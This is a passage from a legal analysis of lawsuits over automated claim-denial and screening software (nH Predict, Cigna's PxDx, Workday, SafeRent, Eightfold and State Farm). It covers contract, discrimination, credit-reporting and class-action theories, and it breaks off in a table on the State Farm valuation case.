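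Two claims survived, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on their care. Judge Tunheim reasoned that a court could compare this statement with what UnitedHealth did without deciding what Medicare requires. In June 2025 he refused to reconsider the ruling but confirmed that the contract claims could rest only on the terms of the plan documents.

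The patients still have a case, but it now depends on whether UnitedHealth let software make decisions that it had promised to leave to clinicians, rather than on whether the software works. UnitedHealth could lose even if every denial was medically correct, and it could win despite many bad denials if clinicians made them. An insurer that wants to avoid a similar lawsuit could give its doctors more time with each file, or it could remove that promise from its documents, which is much cheaper but does nothing for patients.

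The sentence is also too loose to rule out the use of software, since a nurse who consults a forecast is still clinical staff. The plaintiffs will therefore need evidence of how closely staff followed nH Predict. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad range of documents, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

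The remaining class would cover people who bought Medicare Advantage plans from UnitedHealth and have lost benefits because of nH Predict since November 14, 2019. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for class certification and UnitedHealth until March 4, 2027 to oppose it. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, more than four years after it began.

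### What a broken promise is worth

Even if UnitedHealth broke its promise, someone must still calculate the damages. One way is to measure what each patient lost when coverage ended, but that requires examining every patient's medical condition. It would also bring the court close to questions that Medicare law bars it from deciding.

The plaintiffs' main alternative is a "price premium". They say members paid for a plan in which clinicians would review their claims and received a cheaper kind of review instead. In an invented example, if members paid $40 a month but would have paid only $35 had they known, each overpaid by $60 a year. An expert could make one estimate for the whole class, so nobody would have to decide whose denial was wrong.

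This makes the claims much easier to group, but it is worse for the people with the most serious injuries. A patient who lost three weeks of nursing care would get the same $60 for the year as somebody who lost a day. Many Medicare Advantage plans also charge no monthly premium beyond the one that members pay to Medicare, so it may be hard to estimate what those members overpaid.

On August 10, 2026, UnitedHealth asked for permission to raise another defence against this theory, the filed-rate doctrine. When a company has to file its prices with a regulator, the doctrine generally stops customers from suing because an approved price was too high. Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to the federal agency that runs Medicare, and the plaintiffs themselves say these bids produce the premium. If the defence applies, it could remove the damages theory that best suits a class action.

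The deadline for adding defences had passed more than a year earlier. UnitedHealth said it hadn't understood the damages theory well enough to raise the defence sooner, and pointed to a telephone discussion on April 30, 2026. The plaintiffs answered in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that their 2023 complaint had already described overpayment and that they had used the words "price premium" in July 2024. UnitedHealth had also told them in writing on May 14 that it planned to raise the defence, then waited almost three months to ask the judge.

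The plaintiffs appear to have the better argument about timing. On the defence itself, they cite a 2023 decision in which Judge Tunheim declined to apply the doctrine to a practice that an insurer hadn't disclosed to the regulator. The contents of UnitedHealth's bids are therefore important. If officials approved the price without knowing how naviHealth used its software, it is hard to see how they approved a discount for that use.

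### The same software at Humana

Customers of Humana, which also uses naviHealth, filed a similar suit, *Barrows v. Humana*, in federal court in Kentucky in December 2023. They allege that nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement and that Humana disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from the algorithm. One plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, says that she received seven denials for the same care within 30 days, each after she had won an appeal. Humana called the allegations false, according to McKnight's, a trade publication on long-term care, and argued that patients had to use Medicare's appeals process before suing.

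In its *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky followed Judge Tunheim on the contract claims but let more of the case continue.

| Claim | UnitedHealth, February 2025 | Humana, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues | Continues |
| Breach of the duty of good faith | Continues | Continues |
| Unjust enrichment | Preempted | Continues |
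| Fraud | Not in the case | Continues |
| Insurance bad faith | Preempted | Plaintiffs conceded preemption |
| State laws on unfair practices | Preempted | Preempted or conceded |

The courts ruled differently on unjust enrichment because the lawyers wrote the claims differently. UnitedHealth's customers said the company had kept money it owed for medical care, and Medicare law determines what care a plan must cover. Humana's customers said they had paid premiums for a service they never received, a claim a court can check against the contract. One sentence in the Kentucky opinion calls the Humana claim preempted, but the reasoning and the final order both allow it. The fraud claim, which alleges that Humana sold policies without disclosing that an algorithm would make coverage decisions, survived on similar grounds.

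The Humana contract claims could cover a far larger group, because the plaintiffs bring them for everyone who bought a Medicare Advantage plan from the company, including people who never filed an insurance claim. But they may be harder to prove. Humana's *Defendant's Post-Argument Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes the promise at issue as one to work with members' doctors so that members get "the most appropriate care", which is vaguer than a statement that physicians make the decisions. The judge accepted for now that the contract promised an individual assessment, but the plaintiffs will eventually have to show where it says so.

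Humana's case is also moving more slowly than UnitedHealth's. After the ruling, the two sides agreed to give Humana until mid-September 2025 to answer the complaint, almost six months after UnitedHealth answered the complaint against it.

### What the 90% figure measures

Both complaints include the best-known claim about nH Predict, that it is wrong 90% of the time. The figure is based on the plaintiffs' allegation that patients win about nine in ten appeals against denials. The error rate among all denials, including those never appealed, could be very different.

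The Humana complaint also puts the share of policyholders who appeal at roughly 0.2%, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. At that rate, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 denials. The next table shows the overall error rate under different assumptions about them, counting each reversal as an error.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Overall error rate |
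|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10,160 | 10.2% |
| 50% | 50,080 | 50.1% |
| 90% | 90,000 | 90.0% |

The same reversal rate is consistent with every row. The overall rate is probably below 90%, because people are more likely to appeal when their case is strong and their doctor supports them. But it could still be high, because patients recovering from a stroke or a broken hip may be too ill to appeal, and some will give up on a strong case.

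Reversals are an imperfect count of errors. A reviewer may see medical records that the insurer didn't have when it refused to pay. The plaintiffs also allege that insurers pay some late-stage appeals to avoid a final ruling, which would make those reversals tactical. Someone in Merkley's position could add seven reversals to the total during a single episode of care. Even a perfect count of the insurer's wrong denials wouldn't measure the accuracy of the forecasts.

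The appeal rate is better evidence of the insurer's incentives. If each denial saves $10,000, then 100,000 denials save $1 billion, and 180 lost appeals cost $1.8 million. An insurer could lose nine out of ten appeals and still have almost no financial reason to change its methods. This is a strong argument for some kind of group remedy, whatever the true error rate is.

Someone with access to the files could estimate the true rate without much difficulty by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials. A sample of 400 would give an answer to within about five percentage points. The insurers have the files, and under the surviving contract claims they can argue that such a review is irrelevant.

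Denial rates cover every request, whether or not anyone appealed. *Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined denials of post-acute care in Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, denied 10.9% of requests for advance approval of this care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. Humana denied post-acute requests in 2022 at more than 16 times its overall denial rate.

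The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, because naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019. But naviHealth brought its own staff, procedures and software, and any of these could have raised the denial rate. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, so the figure for nursing facilities is more relevant than the overall one. The company also says that medical directors never relied on the program to deny advance approval, and that coordinators stopped using it in those reviews in May 2023. The Senate figures are good evidence that UnitedHealthcare became much stricter, but they don't show how many of the extra denials were mistakes.

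### The Cigna cases

The Cigna cases fall largely under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and Medicare's preemption clause plays no part in them. Several plaintiffs faced a more basic obstacle than preemption, because they couldn't show that PxDx had handled their claims.

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Hilton reported in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Smiley soon left the case. Cigna said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. By June 2024, six named plaintiffs were seeking the benefits Cigna had refused to pay and accusing it of breaching its duties under ERISA and violating California's unfair competition law.

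Cigna then produced a declaration from Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers, who said that Cigna sends separate letters to the patient and the provider whenever it denies a claim through PxDx. She said there were no such letters for Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, Christina Thornhill or Amanda Bredlow. The plaintiffs replied that Cigna often conceals the role of PxDx, but they had no evidence for this. Judge Dale Drozd ruled in March 2025 that the three lacked standing to challenge the use of PxDx.

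The US District Court for the Eastern District of California issued an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Hilton's 2025 article mistakenly describes this ruling as a partial summary judgment for Cigna. The mistake is understandable, because Judge Drozd used the summary judgment standard to decide standing. He did so because whether PxDx had handled a claim overlapped with the merits. For the rest of the order, he assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Courthouse News, a legal news service, described the ruling correctly.

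The order contains the clearest judicial statement so far about doctors who merely approve what software produces. Under Cigna's policies, a medical director was to decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because, by the plaintiffs' own account, doctors used PxDx to issue the denials. Judge Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He found that this reading conflicted with the plain language of the plan, even under the most deferential standard that courts apply to plan administrators. If other judges agree, a deployer that has promised human judgement won't be able to keep that promise by having a person merely sign off on the software's decisions. The plaintiffs still have to prove that Cigna's doctors worked this way.

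But the ruling narrowed what the plaintiffs can win. Judge Drozd dismissed all six plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits because none had identified a plan term that covered their particular treatment. That leaves the alleged breach of duty as the central claim. He confirmed that a court could remedy such a breach by ordering Cigna to change how it handles claims. The plaintiffs also want Cigna to give up money it gained, but he didn't decide whether that remedy is available. They hadn't asked for Cigna to reprocess the denied claims, a remedy that an appeals court had restricted in *Wit v. United Behavioral Health*.

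Randall Rentsch did receive a letter. Cigna told him in 2016 that PxDx had reviewed one of his insurance claims, but he says he learned what that meant only from ProPublica's article. Judge Drozd held that he had sued too late for benefits and under California law. His claim for breach of duty survived because its shorter time limit runs from actual knowledge of the breach, which the letter alone didn't establish. Disclosure therefore protected Cigna from some of his legal claims, which gives firms at least one selfish reason to tell people when software has reviewed their claims.

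The California suit had seven named plaintiffs by mid-2024, but only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh appear as plaintiffs in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Even people who knew they had lost money and had lawyers had trouble finding out whether the software was responsible, so someone without a lawyer has very little chance of doing so.

The plaintiffs' certification motion was originally due on August 22, 2026. In the August stipulation, the two sides agreed to move it to October 29, with Cigna's opposition due on January 11, 2027 and the plaintiffs' reply on March 15. The trial date in the court's schedule is November 30, 2027.

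Cigna's other case, *Snyder v. Cigna*, began in federal court in Connecticut on November 2, 2023. In March 2024 Cigna asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the plaintiffs relied on a misleading news article and misunderstood the review process, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). The suit was still active in March 2026, when the lawyers in the California case agreed to coordinate with it so that each Cigna witness would testify only once for both cases.

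## Lawsuits over automated screening of job applicants, tenants and policyholders

Rejected job applicants rarely have a contract with the employer, let alone one promising that a person will read their application. Most people rejected by screening software therefore can't argue that a company broke its own promise, the argument that allowed the health insurance cases to proceed. They sue under statutes instead. Some allege that the software discriminates in violation of federal and state employment and housing laws. Others allege that the company behind the software violated the federal credit reporting law by secretly compiling reports on them.

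Plaintiffs in a discrimination suit challenge the software's results, but they need a lot of evidence about how it treats different groups. Plaintiffs in a credit reporting suit need much less evidence, and they could win without anyone changing the model.

### Derek Mobley's suit against Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software. He got none of them. One was at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, where he was already doing similar work as a contractor. Another was at the insurer Unum, where he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

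In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday in federal court in San Francisco. He didn't sue the employers, and a case against any one of them would have concerned only a rejection or two. But the federal job discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said that as a software vendor it was neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him file a new one. According to the employment law blog Law and the Workplace (2024), Mobley hadn't said whether the software applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both.

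Mobley's new complaint succeeded in part because the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this. She rejected his argument that Workday was also an employment agency, because Workday didn't find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself.

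At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds its tool to screen out everyone who went to a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers who didn't know about this wouldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be.

She also relied on an older case in which an appeals court held an outside administrator liable, as the employer's agent, for calculating retirement benefits from mortality tables that favoured men. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

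Most software vendors are still safe under this ruling. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company isn't its agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly use machine learning to recommend some applicants and reject others. Many products fall between the two, such as a filter that removes anyone without a nursing licence because the employer ticked a box. A vendor could therefore reduce its legal risk by leaving more of the criteria to its customers, but that would move responsibility to employers, who may be worse at testing for bias.

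### Whether the agent theory can survive on its own

The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024, but the federal government has since turned against such cases. The agency took down its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and in April the president ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. The Supreme Court also ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

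Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that none of this undermines Lin's ruling on agents. Congress put the words "any agent" in the statute without defining them, so courts should give "agent" its ordinary legal meaning, regardless of the EEOC's view.

The ordinary meaning also creates a difficulty, because an agent acts under the control of the person it works for. An employer can't inspect Workday's model or supervise it as it runs. Lin wrote that Workday was not alleged to be under its customers' tight control when she explained why an earlier decision shielding individual supervisors from liability didn't protect a large vendor. Workday could reply that a company outside its customers' control isn't their agent.

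Chang answers that agency law requires only a right of control, even if the employer never uses it. Employers can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results or overrule a rejection. This seems right, but a spreadsheet's users can do most of those things too. Control therefore can't be what separates Workday from the spreadsheet company, and the theory depends heavily on how much the software contributes to the decision. Appeals courts elsewhere have held outside firms liable as employers' agents, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, hasn't yet ruled on a vendor like Workday.

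### What Mobley has to prove about the software

To prove disparate impact, Mobley must show that Workday's screening tools themselves cause a significant disparity. Lin found his allegations sufficient for the case to proceed. Workday said its tools varied by employer, but rejections from so many kinds of employer suggested that the tools shared a component. The overnight emails suggested that software was making the decisions.

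The judge dismissed Derek Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had argued that Workday knew about the unequal effects of its screening tools, which isn't the same as intending them. He can ask to restore those claims if discovery produces evidence of intent.

One man's rejections are very weak statistical evidence of discrimination. If every applicant, regardless of race or age, had a 2% chance of passing the first screen, about 13% of people who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected every time by chance. With a 5% chance of passing, about 0.6% would be, which could still be many people on a platform that, by Workday's count, processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. Mobley's record justified letting him look for evidence, but he needs other applicants' results to prove his case.

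Even those results could mislead if his experts simply added them all together. In this invented example, each employer treats older and younger applicants exactly alike:

| | Older applicants who advance | Younger applicants who advance |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Employer B | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Combined | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |

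The combined ratio is 0.43, far below the four-fifths threshold, only because more of the older people applied to the more selective employer. The experts will have to compare people who applied for similar jobs and separate the effect of Workday's scores from the effect of the employers' own requirements.

Workday denies the allegations. It told the trade publication HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". Even if that is true, the tools could still produce a disparity. Mobley's résumé lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, from which a reader can infer roughly how old he is and that he is probably Black. A model can learn to mark down applicants with old graduation dates without a field for age.

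If the plaintiffs prove a disparity, Workday can still argue that the scores measure something the jobs require. In race cases under Title VII, the plaintiffs can answer by showing that another method would serve the employer as well with less unequal results. This answer could matter more for software than for traditional tests, because a vendor can often train several versions of a model that are about equally accurate and compare their effects.

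### Whether the age law protects rejected applicants

The age claim became the most important part of the case in May 2025, when Lin preliminarily certified it as a nationwide collective action. Workday then argued that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact.

The dispute comes from the wording of the Act. One provision forbids refusing to hire someone because of age. It plainly covers applicants, but courts generally apply it only to intentional discrimination. Disparate impact claims rely on the next provision, which forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in a way that deprives "any individual" of job opportunities, or otherwise harms "his status as an employee", because of age.

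Two federal appeals courts, each sitting as a full court, have held that this second provision does not cover applicants. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled in 2016, and the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled in 2019. Both read the closing words about "his status as an employee" as limiting who the "individual" can be. The Seventh Circuit also noted that Congress added applicants to the matching part of Title VII in 1972 but never added them to the age provision.

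AARP (2026), an advocacy group for people over 50, filed a brief on the other side. It argued that Congress would have had no reason to write "any individual" if it meant only employees. It also relied on *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court applied the same words in Title VII to an employer's tests and diploma requirements. AARP thinks the Court's language was broad enough to cover applicants. But the workers who brought *Griggs* already had jobs at the company, so the Court didn't have to decide whether the words protect applicants.

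Lin ruled for the plaintiffs on March 6, 2026. Workday had cited failed bills that would have added applicants to the Act, but she wrote that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments. Workday had also argued that *Loper Bright* undermined *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers*, a 2017 decision in which another judge of her court let applicants sue. She replied that *Rabin* hadn't depended on deferring to the EEOC. Judges may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and the EEOC's longstanding view that the Act covers applicants persuaded her.

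Two full appeals courts have reached Workday's conclusion, so the question is much closer than the employment lawyer Heather Bussing suggests. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, she calls Workday's arguments "sketchy" and guesses that the company wants to narrow the case before settling it. In July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal the issue to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page.

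The parties may therefore spend years on evidence about age and then learn that federal law never allowed the claim. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with the other two courts, the federal age claim will fail for everyone in the collective action, even if the software did screen out older people. The race and disability claims would survive that ruling, because the statutes they rest on expressly protect applicants.

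### California law as a second route

The plaintiffs now have some protection against that result. By 2026 Mobley had three co-plaintiffs, and they also sued under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act for discrimination based on race, sex and age. A state age claim doesn't depend on the disputed words in the federal statute. Lin dismissed the state claims in March because the plaintiffs hadn't shown a link to California, where some of them don't live. She allowed the claims on June 22 after the plaintiffs amended the complaint.

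The plaintiffs tied their claims to California through Workday itself, alleging that it designs, maintains and controls its tools from its California headquarters and that their applications were scored and rejected from there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that this was enough for Lin even if the applicant and the job were both in another state. Workday objected that this would stretch California law beyond the state's borders. Lin answered that the conduct took place inside California, wherever the injured person lives. At the hearing, she warned that Workday's argument would expose it to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

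The June ruling also strengthens the case against vendors. Workday argued that it could be liable under the California statute only if its customers were. Lin followed a 2023 California Supreme Court decision and held that a vendor is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove a separate case against each employer first. If that holding survives an appeal, it could affect many other vendors, because many hiring software companies have their headquarters in California.

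Lin also let plaintiff Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, pursue a disability claim based on indirect signs of illness. According to the amended complaint, hiring algorithms can detect medical leave or gaps in employment that match a course of treatment. Lin had dismissed an earlier version because it didn't explain how Workday's products could disadvantage people with physical disabilities. In June she decided only that the new allegations were within the permission she had given to amend the complaint. It is still unknown whether Workday's software reacts to such gaps.

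### Fraud screening and homeowners' insurance

*Huskey v. State Farm* is a disparate impact suit over delays in handling insurance claims. Jacqueline Huskey sued State Farm's home insurance company in federal court in Chicago in December 2022. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, she and a second plaintiff, Riian Wynn, say that software for predicting fraud is biased against Black homeowners. The proposed class covers Black customers in certain states who had to send extra paperwork, deal with claims handlers three or more times or wait over a month. A delay can seriously harm someone with a leaking roof even if State Farm eventually pays in full.

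State Farm itself uses the algorithms, so the plaintiffs don't need an agency theory. But their case is harder to bring under the federal Fair Housing Act, which mainly covers selling, renting and financing homes. In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed two of their claims, finding that slow claims handling hadn't made anyone's home unavailable and that the Act's section on housing finance doesn't cover insurers. She allowed a claim under the ban on discrimination in the terms and services connected with housing, because homeowners insurance is closely enough related to home sales. She also found that the plaintiffs had cited statistics and linked them to State Farm's algorithms, which was enough at that stage.

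State Farm also relied on the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which stops certain federal laws from interfering with state insurance regulation. Judge Kendall rejected the argument but left open whether it could succeed later. She also ruled that because Huskey was no longer a customer, she couldn't seek an order changing State Farm's practices. This rule can make it harder to improve a company's software through lawsuits, because customers who leave over bad treatment can still seek money but can't ask the court to stop the treatment.

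In February 2024 a magistrate judge observed that the plaintiffs didn't know whether the software tools they described existed. He didn't know either, and wrote that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He ordered the parties to identify any algorithms that sorted suspicious or complex claims from simple ones before moving on to data on the whole class. Discovery was still going on in February 2026, more than three years after Huskey sued.

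### Tenant scores and housing vouchers

SafeRent sells landlords a score meant to predict whether an applicant will be a reliable tenant. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, filed in federal court in Massachusetts in 2022, Mary Louis and other renters with housing vouchers alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and did not account for their vouchers.

If a public housing agency pays $1,500 of a $2,000 monthly rent, the landlord's risk is mostly limited to the tenant's $500. An old credit card debt is therefore a weaker predictor of that risk than it would be for someone paying the full rent, and a score that treats both tenants alike will understate how reliable the voucher holder is. The plaintiffs alleged that this most harmed Black and Hispanic renters, who are more likely to use vouchers and tend to have lower credit scores. Massachusetts also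 forbids discrimination against people because they receive housing assistance, so part of the case didn't depend on race.

SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, much as Workday says employers do. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley let the federal housing claim proceed against the company. The Fair Housing Act's bans are not limited to landlords, so a score vendor can be liable without meeting a definition like "employer". This makes it somewhat easier for tenants to sue a vendor than for job applicants. The case settled in 2024 before any court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

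The theory also needs less information about the model than Mobley's does. Anyone who knows which facts go into the score can see that the voucher is missing and explain why it should matter. The plaintiffs would still have had to prove the effect on Black and Hispanic renters with data, but they could already name the flaw and a way to correct it.

### A match score as a consumer report

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed a proposed class action against Eightfold AI, another Californian hiring software company, in a California state court on January 20, 2026. They claim that Eightfold produces secret reports on job applicants. One of their lawyers, Jenny Yang, is a former chair of the EEOC, but the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) points out that the suit doesn't claim the algorithm was biased.

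Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* describes Eightfold's match score, which runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. A language model first compares the job description with the applicant's profile. The software then measures factors such as overlapping skills, seniority, the similarity of past employers and resemblance to people who have done well in the job. It combines these measurements into a prediction, using tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes. The employer sees a ranked list. The plaintiffs say that, besides the résumé, Eightfold draws on sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub and on data from other employers.

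Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management. On December 17, 2025, she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through web pages with "eightfold.ai/careers" in the address. She got no interview. She says nobody told her about a report or gave her the chance to see one.

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, when companies kept files on people's drinking, marriages and reputation and sold them to lenders and employers. The Act defines a consumer report broadly enough to include information about someone's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" if its purpose is to help decide whether to employ them. A consumer reporting agency is a company that regularly assembles or evaluates such information in order to supply reports to others. If a match score fits those definitions,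 the Act requires several steps:

- Before getting the report, the employer tells the applicant in a separate document and obtains permission.
- Eightfold gets the employer's certification that it is following the rules, and takes reasonable steps to make the report as accurate as possible.
- Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer sends a copy and a summary of the applicant's rights.
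- If the applicant disputes something, Eightfold investigates and corrects any errors.

The plaintiffs need to show what information Eightfold used, that it sent the result to employers and that it skipped the required steps. Most of that would be the same for every applicant, and the plaintiffs took much of their description of the software from Eightfold's website, patent and privacy policy. They don't have to show that older or Black applicants did worse, or that Kistler would have got the job with a better score.

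For 100,000 applicants with one violation each, the Act's fixed damages of $100 to $1,000 would total $10 million to $100 million, without anyone having to estimate the value of a lost chance at a job. The complaint doesn't mention that these damages are available only for willful violations. It also cites a California statute with a minimum of $10,000 per person but omits that the minimum doesn't apply in class actions.

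Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, a company that breaks the Act through a reasonable misreading of it hasn't done so willfully. Eightfold could therefore lose on the meaning of the Act and still owe no fixed damages for the past, because no court had told it that a match score was a consumer report. The plaintiffs cite a 2024 circular in which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that the Act can cover algorithmic scores for hiring. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, which makes it harder to argue that Eightfold had clear warning when Kistler applied that December.

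### Eightfold's reply

Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company says it makes software that employers build into their own hiring systems for internal use. On this view, employers use the software to evaluate their own applicants from information the applicants supplied, and nobody sells a report.

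The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019) supports this argument. The court held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae wasn't a consumer reporting agency when it licensed software that lenders used to assess loans, because the lenders did the assembling and evaluating. Kistler's best answer is that Eightfold adds its own information, including profiles from outside sources and lessons from other employers' hiring. If the evidence shows that the score depends almost entirely on the résumé and the job description, Eightfold probably has the better case. The law firm ZwillGen also sees this as a weak point for the plaintiffs, since in that case applicants arguably control what the algorithm screens.

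This is close to Workday's argument that it is only a software vendor, but a ruling for Mobley doesn't settle whether the credit reporting law applies. A vendor that takes part in rejecting applicants without collecting any outside information about them would be an employer's agent under the discrimination laws but still fall outside the credit reporting law.

By late April the case had moved to federal court and was still at the pleading stage, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). No ruling on Eightfold's motion had been reported by early December. In federal court Kistler must also show standing, and a missed disclosure may not be enough of an injury. If Kistler failed to show standing, the case would normally return to state court instead of ending.

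### What disclosure would leave untouched

If the plaintiffs win and Eightfold starts sending out match scores, an applicant who finds that the software missed five years of her experience could have that corrected, but one whose facts are right and who scores 2 because the model favours people from certain companies would have little to dispute. The Act regulates the accuracy of reports and how companies use them. It doesn't require a score to predict job performance well or to treat groups equally, and an employer that follows the notice rules can still reject everyone below 3. The plaintiffs' theory would largely not cover software that an employer builds and runs for itself on its own data.

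Tenant screening shows the limits of these rights. The credit reporting law already covers companies that screen tenants, but SafeRent still sold a score that allegedly ignored vouchers. Louis learned from her rejection email that a screening service was responsible, which most job applicants don't find out.

| Theory | Who can be liable | What the plaintiffs must show | Evidence about the model | What a win could bring |
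|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job discrimination (Mobley) | Employers, and vendors acting as their agents | The tool disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification | Results by group for similar jobs, and the tool's part in causing them | Money, and an order to change the tool |
| Housing discrimination (Huskey, SafeRent) | Insurers and landlords, and in one ruling a score vendor | The same, in housing or a related service | Results by group, and which tool or missing factor caused them | Money, and an order to change the tool |
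| Credit reporting (Kistler) | Vendors that count as reporting agencies, and employers that use their reports | The score is a consumer report, and the defendant skipped required steps | Where the data came from and who received the score | Notice, copies and corrections, with $100 to $1,000 for willful violations |

A vendor can deal with the credit reporting theory by adding notices and a dispute process. To be reasonably safe from a discrimination suit, it has to measure how its software treats different groups and change the model if the results are bad, which costs more but helps applicants more. Disclosure would at least let people see what the software did to them. If 500 rejected applicants for similar jobs could compare their scores, they might find a pattern that Mobley had to infer from an email sent at 1:50 a.m.

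## Whether people affected by the same system can sue as one group

Rejected applicants who found a pattern in their scores would still need a judge's permission to sue as a group. They would argue that scoring everyone with the same algorithm is a single policy, so a court can decide once whether it is lawful. The company would reply that the algorithm affected each applicant differently, since one might have got the job with a fairer score and another would have been rejected anyway.

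Courts have ruled both ways. Plaintiffs tend to succeed in suing as a group when a law or contract dictates how the firm must make its decisions, because one wrong step then breaks the rule for everyone. They tend to fail when the firm only owes each person a correct result, because someone must then work out what that result was for each person.

### The biased test in Wal-Mart v. Dukes

The leading case, *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), did not involve software. About 1.5 million women who worked or had worked for Wal-Mart wanted to sue together over pay and promotion. The company let local managers make most of these decisions, and the women said that the managers favoured men. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the women had no common question, because thousands of managers had used their own judgement and the reason one woman missed a promotion wouldn't explain why another did.

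The Court also said that if an employer gives its applicants a biased test, a class of everyone the test may have harmed "clearly would satisfy" the commonality and typicality requirements for a class action. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California quoted this passage in Mobley's case against Workday, in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Screening software looks a lot like such a test, so an employer that replaces its managers' judgement with a score may make itself easier to sue.

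This gives firms a legal reason to keep people involved in decisions, or to say that they do. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can argue that, as in Wal-Mart's case, there were thousands of separate decisions with no common reason for them. That argument is weak if the recruiters follow the score 99% of the time.

All nine justices agreed on two other points. The women couldn't claim back pay through an injunction class, because each would need a separate award. A court also couldn't try a sample of the claims and apply the average result to everyone else. The Court called this "Trial by Formula" and held that Wal-Mart was entitled to defend its treatment of each woman.

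### Why State Farm's customers lost

Clippinger's suit looked more promising than the one against Wal-Mart because the same software had made a deduction for haggling in about 90,000 valuations. The Sixth Circuit still rejected the class by 10 votes to 7. The valuation of her own minivan helps explain why. After she sued, State Farm invoked an appraisal procedure in the policy, and three appraisers valued the van.

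| Valuation | Amount | Compared with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Software's report | $14,490 | |
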